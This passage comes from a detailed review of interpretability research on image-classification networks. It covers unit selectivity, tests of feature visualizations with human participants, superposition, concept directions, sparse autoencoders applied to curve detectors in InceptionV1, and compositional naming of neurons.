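Precision also doesn't measure how many examples a unit misses, as unit 1199 in fc6 shows. Of the 60 photographs that activate it most, 59 show Monarch butterflies, far more than the 75% that Zhou and colleagues required. But the collection contains 1,241 Monarchs, so a threshold that admits only those 60 photographs misses 95% of the Monarchs. The unit's average activation for a Monarch is 39, compared with a maximum of 95, and 72 Monarchs don't activate it at all.

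A lower threshold would catch more butterflies. To find the best compromise for each unit, Gale and colleagues used a measure called informedness:

informedness = hit rate − false-alarm rate

Informedness, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a unit that is active equally often with and without the object. The Monarch butterfly unit reaches 0.82 at its best threshold, yet nearly all the photographs that activate it above that threshold show something else. Gale and colleagues put the share at more than 99%, but their other figures imply slightly less. The unit gives zero for 6% of Monarchs, so its hit rate is at most 94%. Its false-alarm rate is therefore at most 12%, and at most 98.7% of the photographs above the threshold show something else. This share is so high because only about one photograph in 580 shows a Monarch.

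No sampled unit did much better. At each unit's best threshold, at least 96% of the photographs that scored above the threshold came from other categories. The researchers also measured what share of a category's photographs a unit could detect before its first false alarm. The best unit, unit 255 in fc7, which also responds most strongly to Monarchs, detected 8%. They found a similar pattern when they let 5% of the active photographs come from other categories, so a few mislabelled images can't explain the low figure.

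The comparison underrates units that detect something other than an ImageNet category. A unit for dogs' heads would spread its strongest responses over many breeds and get a low precision for each. This matters most in conv5, where earlier studies had found units for parts, textures and broad kinds of object. The results are strong evidence that the sampled units don't reliably detect any single ImageNet category, but weaker evidence that they don't detect heads, wheels or dogs in general.

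### Bus units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet

Gale and colleagues partly avoided this problem by testing units that Network Dissection had already named "bus". They combined ImageNet's three bus categories and used 100 photographs from every ImageNet category, so 300 of the 100,000 test images showed buses. They counted a unit as active on an image if its value was above zero.

| Network and training photographs | Unit | IoU for "bus" | Active on buses | Active on other images | Buses among the 100 strongest | CCMAS |
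|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Places | 20 | 0.15 | 99.0% | 49.1% | 53 | 0.82 |
| GoogLeNet, Places | 824 | 0.17 | 100.0% | 91.4% | 27 | 0.55 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 494 | 0.11 | 99.0% | 82.4% | 0 | 0.52 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 828 | 0.10 | 100.0% | 72.6% | 45 | 0.72 |

Unit 828 is active for every image of a bus, but also for nearly three quarters of other images. Knowing that the unit is active therefore raises the probability that an image shows a bus only from 0.30% to 0.41%. Its CCMAS is still 0.72, because its average activation is 109.4 for buses and 17.6 for other images.

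However, zero is an extremely low threshold, and nobody had proposed using it to detect buses. Network Dissection uses only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations. Of the 100 images that activate unit 828 most, 45 are labeled as buses, 150 times as many as expected by chance. A strong response from this unit is therefore good evidence of a bus, though a weak one is almost no evidence. Some of the other 55 images may also contain buses, since ImageNet gives each image only one label, which may name something else in the scene.

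Unit 494 is harder to defend. It has the highest IoU for "bus" in its network, but none of its 100 strongest images contains a bus. The four example pictures of the unit on Network Dissection's own website don't show one either. About a third of the 25 bus units in this GoogLeNet have a precision that rounds to zero. The highest precision among them is 58%, so all 25 would have failed Zhou and colleagues' original requirement of 75%. An IoU above 0.04 evidently doesn't guarantee that buses are among the things a unit responds to most strongly.

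### An airplane unit that is right 85.6% of the time

Reported accuracy can also hide false alarms. Unit 150, the airplane unit that Bau and colleagues found in their VGG-16 scene network, had a balanced accuracy of 85.6% on ImageNet. Balanced accuracy gives airplane images as a group the same weight as all other images combined, however rare airplanes are.

The paper's main text doesn't give the two error rates separately. Suppose both are 14.4%, so the unit misses 14.4% of airplanes and is active on 14.4% of other images. Suppose also that ImageNet's 1,000 categories, two of which are airplanes, are equally common. Then 100,000 images would include 200 airplanes, and the unit would detect 171 of them. It would also be active on 14,371 of the other 99,800 images, so only about 1.2% of the images that activate it would show an airplane.

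This figure is calculated rather than measured, and it depends on how the errors divide between misses and false alarms. The same balanced accuracy could come from more misses and fewer false alarms. But for even half the images that activate the unit to show airplanes, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.14%, with a hit rate of 71%. The share of correct detections also depends on how common airplanes are in the collection. In photographs of airfields and hangars, most of the unit's detections could be correct at the same error rates.

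### Why a network can use unreliable units

A network can recognize an airplane without relying on one unit alone, because the next layer takes a weighted sum of many units' activations. That sum depends on how strongly each unit activates, not just on whether it exceeds a threshold. A typical bus image adds about six times as much to the sum through unit 828 as a typical image of something else does.

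Combining units can also make up for high error rates. As an illustration, suppose a network had several units as good as the airplane unit, each with error rates of 14.4%, and that they made their mistakes independently. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of an airplane when all of them are active:

| Units active | Probability that the image shows an airplane |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 6.6% |
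| 3 | 30% |
| 4 | 71% |
| 5 | 94% |

The errors of real units aren't independent. Two units that both respond to white, rounded objects would be wrong on many of the same images, so the second would add less than the table suggests. Units that respond to different things, such as wings, runways and sky, could provide evidence that is more independent. Bau and colleagues report that different combinations of units support each class of scene, and they interpret the units as breaking classification into simpler problems. Their ablations fit this account, since 20 units were enough to recognize ski resorts almost as well as the full layer.

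Perfectly selective units may be unnecessary in a network that handles one image at a time. Gale and colleagues contrast AlexNet with small recurrent networks from earlier work by Jeffrey Bowers of the Bristol group. Recurrent networks process a sequence step by step. Bowers's networks developed units that separated one letter or word completely from all others when they had to recall a series of words, but not when they learned the words one at a time. Bowers and colleagues suggest that separate units keep several remembered items from blending into an ambiguous pattern. But the recurrent networks were much smaller than AlexNet, so size could also account for the difference.

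The two sides are partly defending different claims. Zhou and colleagues' top images show that a unit's strongest responses are to lamps or buses. Gale and colleagues tested whether a unit responds to most examples of an object and to little else, and their results are strong evidence against that. Bau and colleagues' ablations test whether the network uses the unit, which it can do even if the unit has a poor hit rate, as when a bad airplane detector helps the network recognize airfields.

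Gale and colleagues accept that how selective a unit must be to count as a detector is a question of terminology. As one reasonable standard, they suggest that a unit should have some threshold at which hits outnumber both misses and false alarms. This standard is far below perfection, but it is still very hard to meet for rare objects in a large collection. Hit and false-alarm rates are therefore more informative than the word "detector", provided that the researchers also report how common the object was.

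### Claims that an experiment could refute

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos trace such disputes to claims too vague to test. They start with the claim that selective units are the "foundation" of how a network functions. Nobody could refute this, because it leaves unclear what would happen if it were false. Predicting that selective units exist is better, but finding them reveals little about what they do. It is more informative to predict that accuracy will fall when researchers remove them.

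The strongest ablation test specifies a feature and compares two explanations of how the network represents it. If a network depends on single units for curves, removing those units should lower accuracy on images of round objects, and removing the most selective ones should lower it most. If the network instead represents curves across many units, removing a direction that combines them should lower accuracy more than removing any single unit. Either prediction could be wrong, and the studies of curve units in InceptionV1 leave the question open because they mainly tested what the units respond to and how their weights produce those responses.

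Leavitt and Morcos accept pictures and intuition as a starting point, and they praise the experiments in which Bau and colleagues removed windows and people from generated images. They object when researchers treat a picture as the result. One of their examples, taken from Ferenc Huszár, is a unit that responds to images of random noise. An image optimized for that unit could be a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the noisy images that normally activate it.

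*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares interpretability research to psychology before its replication crisis and points to the remedies psychology adopted, including registering hypotheses in advance and correcting for multiple comparisons. The second remedy applies to Network Dissection, which keeps the best of more than a thousand possible matches for each unit.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that studies based on interventions now come closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard, with hypotheses that are weakly to moderately falsifiable. It argues that using them to repair a network would also require a unit whose role stays stable, interventions with predictable effects, and a clear criterion for failure.

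### Do optimized images help people predict a unit's responses?

If an optimized image shows what a unit detects, seeing it should help people predict the unit's responses. Gale and colleagues first checked whether people could recognize anything in such images. For each of 3,299 AlexNet units, five or six people looked at 100 images optimized for the unit and said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. In conv5, at least 80% of the viewers saw something in common for only 4.3% of the units, or about 11 of 256. In the output layer, where each unit stands for a known category, the figure was 59.3%.

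The question excluded colours, shapes and textures, so many of the other units may have had a clear theme that didn't count. Even when people recognized an object, the measures could still disagree about it. People saw dogs in unit 183 of conv5, and the photograph that activated it most strongly was of a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest CCMAS was "monitor".

Borowski and colleagues asked people to predict which of two photographs would activate a unit more. Participants were right 82% of the time when given optimized images as references and 92% of the time when given natural ones. Without any reference images, they were close to chance. Participants were more confident with natural images than with optimized ones, and answered almost four seconds faster.

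The advantage of natural images persisted in several variations of the experiment. With one reference image instead of nine, the scores were about 65% for optimized images and 73% for natural ones. People familiar with convolutional networks did no better than others. Units that researchers had picked for their clear visualizations were only slightly easier than randomly chosen ones, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. This weakens the suspicion that published examples are far easier to interpret than other units.

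Defenders of feature visualization could object that natural images had an unfair advantage, since participants were predicting responses to other natural images. Borowski and colleagues reply that researchers mainly want to explain how units respond to such images. But their test couldn't show whether participants knew which part of a photograph mattered. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, someone who thinks it responds to whole dogs will usually still choose the right photograph.

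In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether optimized images isolate the cause of a unit's response. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit of InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. The patch reduced the activation as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. If optimized images isolate the cause of the response, they should help participants choose correctly.

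There were 50 participants for each kind of reference image. Those who saw optimized images were right about 67% of the time, compared with 60% for those who saw none. Participants scored 66% or 67% with natural images, a mixture of natural and optimized images, or natural images blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and did only slightly better, so a lack of effort or expertise doesn't explain the low scores. Some simple rules that ignore the unit, such as choosing the copy in which the main object is still visible, reached 63%.

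*Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes measuring an explanation by the improvement it brings:

utility = P(correct with the explanation) − P(correct without it)

By this measure, optimized images improved people's performance by roughly 32 percentage points in Borowski and colleagues' test but only about 7 in the test with patches. They help people much more with recognizing the kind of photograph that activates a unit than with identifying the part responsible. However, the patches had a fixed size and shape and often couldn't cover exactly the part that mattered, which may have limited how well anyone could do.

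### Responses just below the top

Both experiments used photographs from the extremes of a unit's range. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the choice between two photographs for 767 units in nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants. For the easiest pairs, participants scored about 80% in every network when shown natural reference images, which were always more helpful than optimized ones. Newer and larger networks were no easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs were slightly harder.

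The researchers then made the task harder for two versions of ResNet-50. They kept the same extreme reference images but took the photographs in the question from less extreme parts of the unit's range, beginning at the 99th percentile. Scores fell sharply with natural reference images and came close to chance with optimized ones. Yet the 99th percentile is still a very high activation, since only about 13,000 photographs in a collection of 1.3 million would activate the unit more.

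The distributions of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, with no sign that units had a separate kind of response at the top, which would have made this comparison unfair. The units that people understood best in the easy test were not always the ones they understood best in the harder one. The result is direct evidence that people can learn to recognize a unit's most extreme responses and still know little about the rest, a concern that applies to all top images.

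### Making a visualization show something else

Geirhos and colleagues altered InceptionV1 to test whether a unit's visualization could be completely unrelated to how the unit responds to photographs. In one example, they took the output units for feathers and doughnuts and added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from the images that arise while a visualization is being optimized. The two kinds of image are easy to tell apart because optimization starts from random noise and ends with an artificial-looking picture. The classifier was right 99.49% of the time.

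The classifier switches between two signals. When the input is a photograph, it pushes the doughnut signal below zero, so ReLU removes it and a new unit passes on the feather signal. During optimization, the classifier removes the feather signal instead. The new unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a doughnut. Applying this method to every unit in the last layer lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small change, the method could make a visualization show the Mona Lisa.

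A second method, which needs no classifier, uses the fact that optimized images activate units much more strongly than photographs do. Geirhos and colleagues added components to a ResNet-50 that stay at zero for natural images and activate only at those extreme levels. All 512 units in one layer then had almost the same visualization, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

These experiments show that a visualization can't by itself prove what a unit does with photographs. They don't show that existing visualizations are wrong, because there is no obvious reason for ordinary training to produce such a switch. Geirhos and colleagues also argue mathematically that visualizations are guaranteed to be reliable only if researchers already know a good deal about the network's structure. When they compared photographs with visualizations in an unaltered InceptionV1, the two activated rather different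 units in the earlier layers, which suggests that the problem isn't only theoretical. It affects the case for curve detectors less than most, because that case also rests on drawn curves, photographs from every activation level and the weights.

### Newer visualizations and newer tests

Better visualization methods may make the pictures more useful. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a version of the patch test with 174 participants and a newer method called MACO. The visualization method significantly affected how often participants chose correctly. But the test used units in the output layer, which stand for known categories, so it doesn't show that MACO would help with hidden units, the ones that need explaining.

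*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) replaces the choice between two pictures with a finer test for recent vision networks. Participants click on the part of an image where they think a feature is active. The score is 0.5 if the activation at that point equals the image's average, and it rises to 1 at the strongest point. To test whether they can also say what a feature responds to, participants describe some of the features in their own words, and another network measures how well the descriptions match images of the feature.

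By contrast, *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measures how clear the pictures look. Four people and two AI models rated images for 100 features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features out of a large learned set. The raters, who didn't know which method had produced which images, gave the paper's own method, EnergyDPS, higher scores than MACO for showing a clear common theme. However, they didn't predict any responses, and a clear theme isn't necessarily the right one, since the doughnuts in Geirhos and colleagues' altered network might also have scored well.

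## Units that respond to several things, and features spread over several units

A picture with one clear theme is misleading if the unit responds to several unrelated things. InceptionV1 unit 4e:55 (number 55 in layer mixed4e) responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Its optimized images show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Olah and colleagues concluded that the three have no shared feature that the unit detects, although headlights and a grille look a little like a face.

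Polysemantic units make circuits much harder to interpret. If a unit that responds to five things feeds another unit that responds to five things, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and the weight alone doesn't show which matter.

### A car feature spread over dog units

One unit in layer 4c detects cars, using windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. The weights to the next layer spread the car signal over several units that mainly seem to detect dogs, rather than keeping it in a single car unit.

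This circuit counts against the simple explanation that polysemantic units arise because the network never learned to tell two things apart. InceptionV1 had a clean car unit and then mixed its signal with others. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it saves units for more important tasks. Later layers can still recover the dog signal as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, so a dog looking out of a car window would be a hard case. However, Olah and colleagues describe only one such circuit, which they inferred from the weights without testing how well later layers separate the two signals.

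### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the idea in networks small enough to understand completely. They treat each feature as a direction. If feature i has direction Wᵢ and is present with strength xᵢ, the layer's activations are

activations = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

A layer with two units has room for only two directions at right angles to each other. If it represents three features, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition.

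Suppose two units have to represent cats, cars and lamps. The most even arrangement puts the three features' directions 120 degrees apart, for example at (0.50, 0.87) for cats, (0.50, −0.87) for cars and (−1, 0) for lamps. The next layer measures how much of a feature is present by multiplying each unit's activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and adding the products.

| Image contains | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Cat reading | Car reading | Lamp reading |
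|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Car | 0.50 | −0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Lamp | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, its reading is 1 and the other two readings are negative. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the next layer receives the correct values. When a cat and a car appear together, both of their readings drop to half. When all three features are present, their directions cancel out and all three readings are zero, the same as for an image with none of the features.

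How much this matters depends on how often features appear together. If each of the three appears independently in 5% of images, two or more appear together in only about 0.7% of images, compared with 50% if each appears in half of them. Superposition therefore causes few problems when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most images.

Examined alone, unit 1 looks polysemantic because it responds equally to cats and cars, while unit 2 looks like a clean cat detector. The images that most activate each unit include no lamps, although the layer represents lamps just as well as cats. A list of what each unit detects can therefore leave out a feature entirely, even when some of the units seem to detect only one thing.

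A real convolutional layer is in one way harder than the example, because its outputs after ReLU can't be negative. Two patterns of activity therefore can't point in opposite directions, and any overlap between them is positive. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) describes positive overlap as the harmful kind, because it makes one feature look like a weak version of another. The next layer has to cancel the overlap with negative weights or a negative constant. Real layers also have the advantage of hundreds of units. The number of directions at exact right angles equals the number of units, but the number at nearly right angles can grow exponentially with it.

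Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were often present, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce superposition, but the researchers say it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks.

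According to *Spectral Superposition* (2026), Hollard and colleagues found that certain designs with narrow layers increased the overlap between features in small convolutional image classifiers, which limited their accuracy. Lack of room may not be the only reason units respond to several things. The same survey of earlier work notes that this can happen even when good performance doesn't require it. It also describes a method called PURE, which splits a polysemantic unit into purer ones by separating the circuits that feed it.

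### Learning a direction for each concept

If a layer stores features as directions, researchers can look for the direction that best matches a concept instead of the single unit that best matches it. Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi of Oxford did this in *Net2Vec*, mainly with an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They expected single units to be inadequate because a layer has far fewer units than there are things to recognize in a complex scene.

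They used the labelled images of Network Dissection and the same rule for when a unit counts as active, its top 0.5% of values. For each concept they learned one weight per unit, and predicted the concept's outline with

M = σ(Σ wₖ · [Aₖ > Tₖ])

Here Aₖ is the activation of unit k at one position, Tₖ is its threshold, and the bracket is 1 if the unit is active there and 0 otherwise. The function σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1, and the position belongs to the predicted outline if that value is above one half. Training adjusted the weights to make the predicted outlines match the labelled ones. The researchers then compared each combination with the best single unit on separate validation images.

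In a second test, Fong and Vedaldi used a weighted sum of the units' average activations to predict whether an image contained the concept. The table gives the share of concepts for which the learned combination did at least as well as the best single unit.

| Task | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining the concept | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
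| Deciding whether it is present | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

In networks trained with labels, combinations of units outlined concepts two to four times as well as single units. In five AlexNets trained without human labels, they did so five to six times as well, which suggests that those networks spread concepts over more units. Most of the failures involved concepts with few training images or very small objects. Of the 133 concepts for which the combination did worse than the single unit on the second test in conv5, 103 had no more than 20 training images, so those failures reflect the training more than the network.

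The gains in outlining overstate how widely concepts are spread across units. A single unit marks too few pixels to score well on a concept that covers as much of an image as the average colour does, whereas a combination can mark every position where any of its units is active. This may explain why colours needed 128 units for the best outlines, while objects needed 16 and parts and materials only eight. The second test avoids this problem because it uses no outlines or thresholds, and combinations beat single units on it about as often as they did in outlining. Performance on the second test stopped improving at about 15 units for scenes and 50 for most other categories, in line with the counts that Agrawal and colleagues had reported four years earlier.

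Some units also matched more than one concept. Unit 66 in conv5 responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, a sensible combination that none of those names describes alone. But conv5 had only 256 units for 682 concepts to outline, so some unit had to be the best match for more than one concept, whatever the network had learned.

For 82% of the concepts in conv5, units with a higher IoU for the concept tended to get larger positive weights in the combination. A unit that Network Dissection labels "dog" is therefore likely to be an important part of the dog direction. But the dog unit was inactive in many photographs of dogs, and the combination produced recognizable outlines in photographs where that unit produced almost nothing.

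A learned direction also depends on the task used to learn it. When the task was to outline dogs, the closest other directions were those for cats and horses, but when it was to decide whether an image contained a dog, the closest were those for muzzles and paws. So there is no unique "dog direction", and a good result doesn't show that the network's later layers use the same combination. The method also can find only features that someone has labeled.

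### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions without labels

Sparse autoencoders find features without labels. They express a layer's activations in terms of a few features from a large learned set. Researchers first used them widely on language models, and Gorton applied them to the first five convolutional layers of InceptionV1, where the curve detectors are.

Gorton largely followed the recipe in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). If x is the list of activations at one position, the autoencoder calculates

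f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The first line turns the activations into a longer list of feature values, f. The second rebuilds the activations from those values. Each column of W_d is the direction dᵢ of one feature. Training minimizes the average, over many positions, of

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The first term measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the real ones. The second adds a penalty for every feature in use, and λ sets the size of that penalty. Multiplying by the length of the direction, ‖dᵢ‖, prevents the autoencoder from lowering the penalty by shrinking all the feature values and lengthening the directions to compensate. Minimizing the loss favors short, accurate descriptions of the activations, but neither term refers to curves or measures whether people can understand the features.

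For layers 3a and 3b, each autoencoder had eight times as many features as the units it described, and λ was 0.0000035. Gorton took activations from ten positions in each ImageNet training image and trained on 5 billion activations in total, counting repeats. Because most positions show little more than background, Gorton was more likely to choose positions with strong activity. To save computing time, each autoencoder covered only one of the layer's parallel branches, which in 3b was the one containing the curve units.

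### The missing curve detectors

*Zoom In* and *Curve Detectors* had both described the curve units as together covering every orientation, although the plots showed gaps. The autoencoder found features that closely matched the known curve units, and also found curve features for several orientations at which no unit responded.

Gorton tested the match with drawn curves, as in the 2020 study. On the circular plots, the new features had the same petal shape as the old units and lay in the gaps between them. For features in general, the paper shows photographs from ten evenly spaced intervals of activation, not just the strongest. This guards against the usual problem with top images, which can fail to show what a feature responds to at weaker activations.

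The autoencoder received no information about which units people had called curve detectors, so its rediscovery of them is good evidence that researchers had not singled out those units arbitrarily. The new features show that the list of what each unit detects had left out something the layer represents, just as such a list left out lamps in the example of two units.

The drawn curves test only what the new features respond to. Gorton didn't remove the features to see what the network loses, or trace their weights, so the study doesn't show whether later layers use them as they use the curve units. In an earlier, preliminary test on a small language model, Anthropic found that changing the value of an autoencoder's feature generally disturbed the output more than random changes of the same size. That result may not carry over to curves in InceptionV1.

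### Splitting units that nobody could interpret

The OpenAI researchers had been unable to categorize unit 44 in conv2d1, the network's second layer. The autoencoder divided the unit's activity among several features, which respond to gradual changes in brightness in various directions, contrasts between colours, and complex edge patterns. One of these features is a fairly pure detector of brightness gradients. The unit's responses looked jumbled because it contributed to all of these features.

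Unit 3b:376 had seemed easier to understand. It detects boundaries between objects and responds more strongly to those with fur on one side. The autoencoder replaced it with two features for the same orientation, one for boundaries in general and one for boundaries with fur.

The most detailed case is 3b:359, a "double curve" unit that responds to curves in two very different orientations. Its three main features were a detector for each curve and another double-curve detector. Gorton suspected that the third was an autoencoder error and trained two more autoencoders with a higher λ. As λ rose, the largest activation of the double-curve feature fell, and those of the two single-curve features grew.

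This fits the suspicion, but it also shows that the list of features depends on λ, which the researcher chooses. The layer has a double-curve feature at one value of λ and almost none at another. Comparing losses can't show which description is right, because changing λ changes the loss. Photographs that contain both curves would be a better test, since a real double-curve feature should be useful there in a way that the two single-curve features aren't.

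Gorton presented the work at a 2024 workshop as a very early report and offered the features as examples, without counting how many units the method could split. A later version of the paper corrects its assumption that each feature stays within one branch of the layer. An autoencoder trained on all of 3b showed that many features probably spread across branches, and that even the most concentrated had only about 80% of its positive weight in the branch with the curve units. Curve features were among the most concentrated, so the mistake affects them least. An autoencoder that covers a single branch may still miss other features.

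### Features that change from run to run

Researchers have since used sparse autoencoders to look for object parts, textures and other concepts in many vision networks, as *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to an aircraft classifier, and *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) applies them to a convolutional network for images of neurons.

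Two autoencoders trained on the same activations often find different features, which casts doubt on whether the network really uses those features. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports four training runs on activations from vision networks. The runs differed only in their random seed, which sets the autoencoder's starting weights. On DINOv2, a large network trained without labels, the learned directions agreed across runs at only about 0.5 on a measure based on the angle between them. The runs used a TopK autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of the largest feature values instead of penalizing each one.

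Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found the same problem in language models. In one autoencoder with 131,000 features, only 30% also appeared in runs with other seeds. They recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses. In their experiments, the type of autoencoder that Gorton trained, with ReLU and a penalty on each feature, was more stable than TopK. That is mildly reassuring about the curve features, and so is their match to units that exist whatever the autoencoder's seed. But Gorton reported no comparison between seeds, so the new features lack this check.

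*Archetypal SAE* also proposed restricting the directions the autoencoder may learn as a remedy, and reported much more stable results. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes that stability to the fact that all the runs started from identical directions, and so agreed perfectly before training began. When the runs started from different directions, the restriction did not improve stability.

The instability may matter less than the raw figures suggest. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in similar form in another run. In their language models, the stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the output, and removing an unstable feature usually had little effect. Using artificial data, they also showed how a feature could be unstable without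 being noise. If something in the network occupies a plane instead of a single direction, every run can find the plane but may divide it into directions differently.

### One continuous orientation or many curve features

Curve orientation is a natural candidate for a feature with more than one dimension, because it varies continuously and returns to its starting point after a full turn. Two numbers are enough to describe a position on a circle. A sparse autoencoder uses many features instead, each responding to one short arc, because each feature has a fixed direction and its activation can't be negative.

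*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) tested this with points on a circle, a simple example of a manifold (a continuous set of points, such as a circle or the surface of a sphere). The loss kept falling as the autoencoder divided the circle among dozens of features, so the number of features reflected the autoencoder's size. The paper warns that a large autoencoder may use its features for ever finer slices of something common and miss something rare. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found the same slicing in a language model, where each feature responded to a limited region of a manifold, much like a tuning curve in the brain.

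If the layer represents orientation continuously, an autoencoder with enough features will find a curve detector for any missing orientation, so the total number of curve detectors is not a property of InceptionV1. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, mentions evidence that the curve features form a manifold. Gorton kept separate features but recorded how they are related by training an autoencoder to predict, from the original image alone, the activations in 3b for 16 rotations of the image and their mirror images. Features that differ only by a rotation or a reflection then fall into the same family. Curve features matched themselves only after a full turn, while a line feature also did so after half a turn, as their shapes suggest.

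Fel and colleagues grouped the autoencoder's directions into blocks and penalized the number of active blocks instead of the number of active directions. The values within an active block can vary freely. Their overall size shows how strongly a concept is present, and their proportions show which version of it is present. For curves, the proportions would give the orientation.

In layer 3b, one block stayed active for drawn curves at every orientation, while each unit and each ordinary feature responded to only a narrow range of orientations. This is only weak evidence that the network treats the ten curve units as related. The block had 16 dimensions, more than enough to hold the separate directions of all ten units, so it could have responded to every orientation even if the network treated them as unrelated detectors.

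The pattern inside the block, a loop that Fel and colleagues divided into components, is more informative. The components that repeat after a full turn, half a turn and a third of a turn together account for 89% of the loop's variation. Ten unrelated detectors would not be expected to combine into so few smooth components, but ten detectors with broad, overlapping responses would also trace a fairly smooth loop. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that enough such components can describe any set of responses, but their result differed clearly from a random baseline.

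Blocks also did better in the other tests. On artificial data made by adding up circles, spheres and similar shapes, they recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each shape, compared with about 53% for a TopK autoencoder. The data matched the assumptions behind the blocks, so this shows that the method works when those assumptions hold. The results for DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, are more independent. Blocks of two to four dimensions described its activations in fewer bits than single directions did, and blocks that could use up to 16 dimensions used only about three on average.

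A continuous variable is probably the better description of what 3b represents about curves, because it explains the gaps, the echoes in earlier layers and why autoencoders easily find more detectors. The ten units are still meaningful individually, because ReLU acts on each one separately and the circle units in the next layer weight each one according to its orientation. Researchers could test which description better fits the rest of the network by moving the activations along the loop to an orientation in one of the gaps and checking whether later shape units respond as they do to a drawn curve. Fel and colleagues have used similar manipulations to steer a network that generates images, but their study of curves only measured responses.

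## Naming methods since Network Dissection, and how names are tested

Network Dissection gives each unit a single name from a fixed list, based on only the strongest 0.5% of its activations. Since 2020, researchers have found ways around each of these limits. They have also developed stricter tests of names, and the newer methods do worse on them than their best examples suggest.

### Formulas instead of single words

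Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept Network Dissection's masks and IoU scores but searched for logical formulas built with AND, OR and NOT. They described one unit as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". To score this formula, they counted a pixel as a match if its labels included water or river but not blue.

They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of an 18-layer ResNet trained to recognize scenes, using 1,105 concepts. If OR, AND and AND NOT are the ways of joining concepts, there are about 12 billion formulas with three concepts, counting different orders separately. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) notes that testing every formula is infeasible in most settings that researchers study. Mu and Andreas therefore used a beam search, which follows only the most promising formulas:

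1. Score every single concept and keep the ten with the highest IoU.
2. Join each of these ten to every concept in the vocabulary, in each allowed way. This gives about 33,000 new formulas.
3. Score the new formulas and keep the best ten.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the formulas reach the maximum length, then choose the best.

The mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single words to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. For example, Network Dissection names unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula that includes tennis courts, baseball fields and volleyball courts but excludes football fields reaches 0.17, which suggests that "sports field" is a better description of the unit.

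Some of the gain is automatic, though. The search can always choose a shorter formula, so allowing longer ones can't lower the best score on the same images. Each extra concept also gives the search more than a thousand new chances to match accidental details of those images. The formula for unit 106 ends with "AND NOT railing", which could describe how the unit behaves in general or just fit a few photographs. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compares naming to machine learning in reverse and uses this to derive guarantees for when a name is faithful to the unit.

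The gain was much smaller on images that the search had not used. Oikarinen and colleagues used names to predict the activations of units in a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.124 for Network Dissection's single words and 0.140 for formulas of three concepts. The test put both methods at a disadvantage because their vocabulary lacks many of the animal species that an ImageNet network recognizes.

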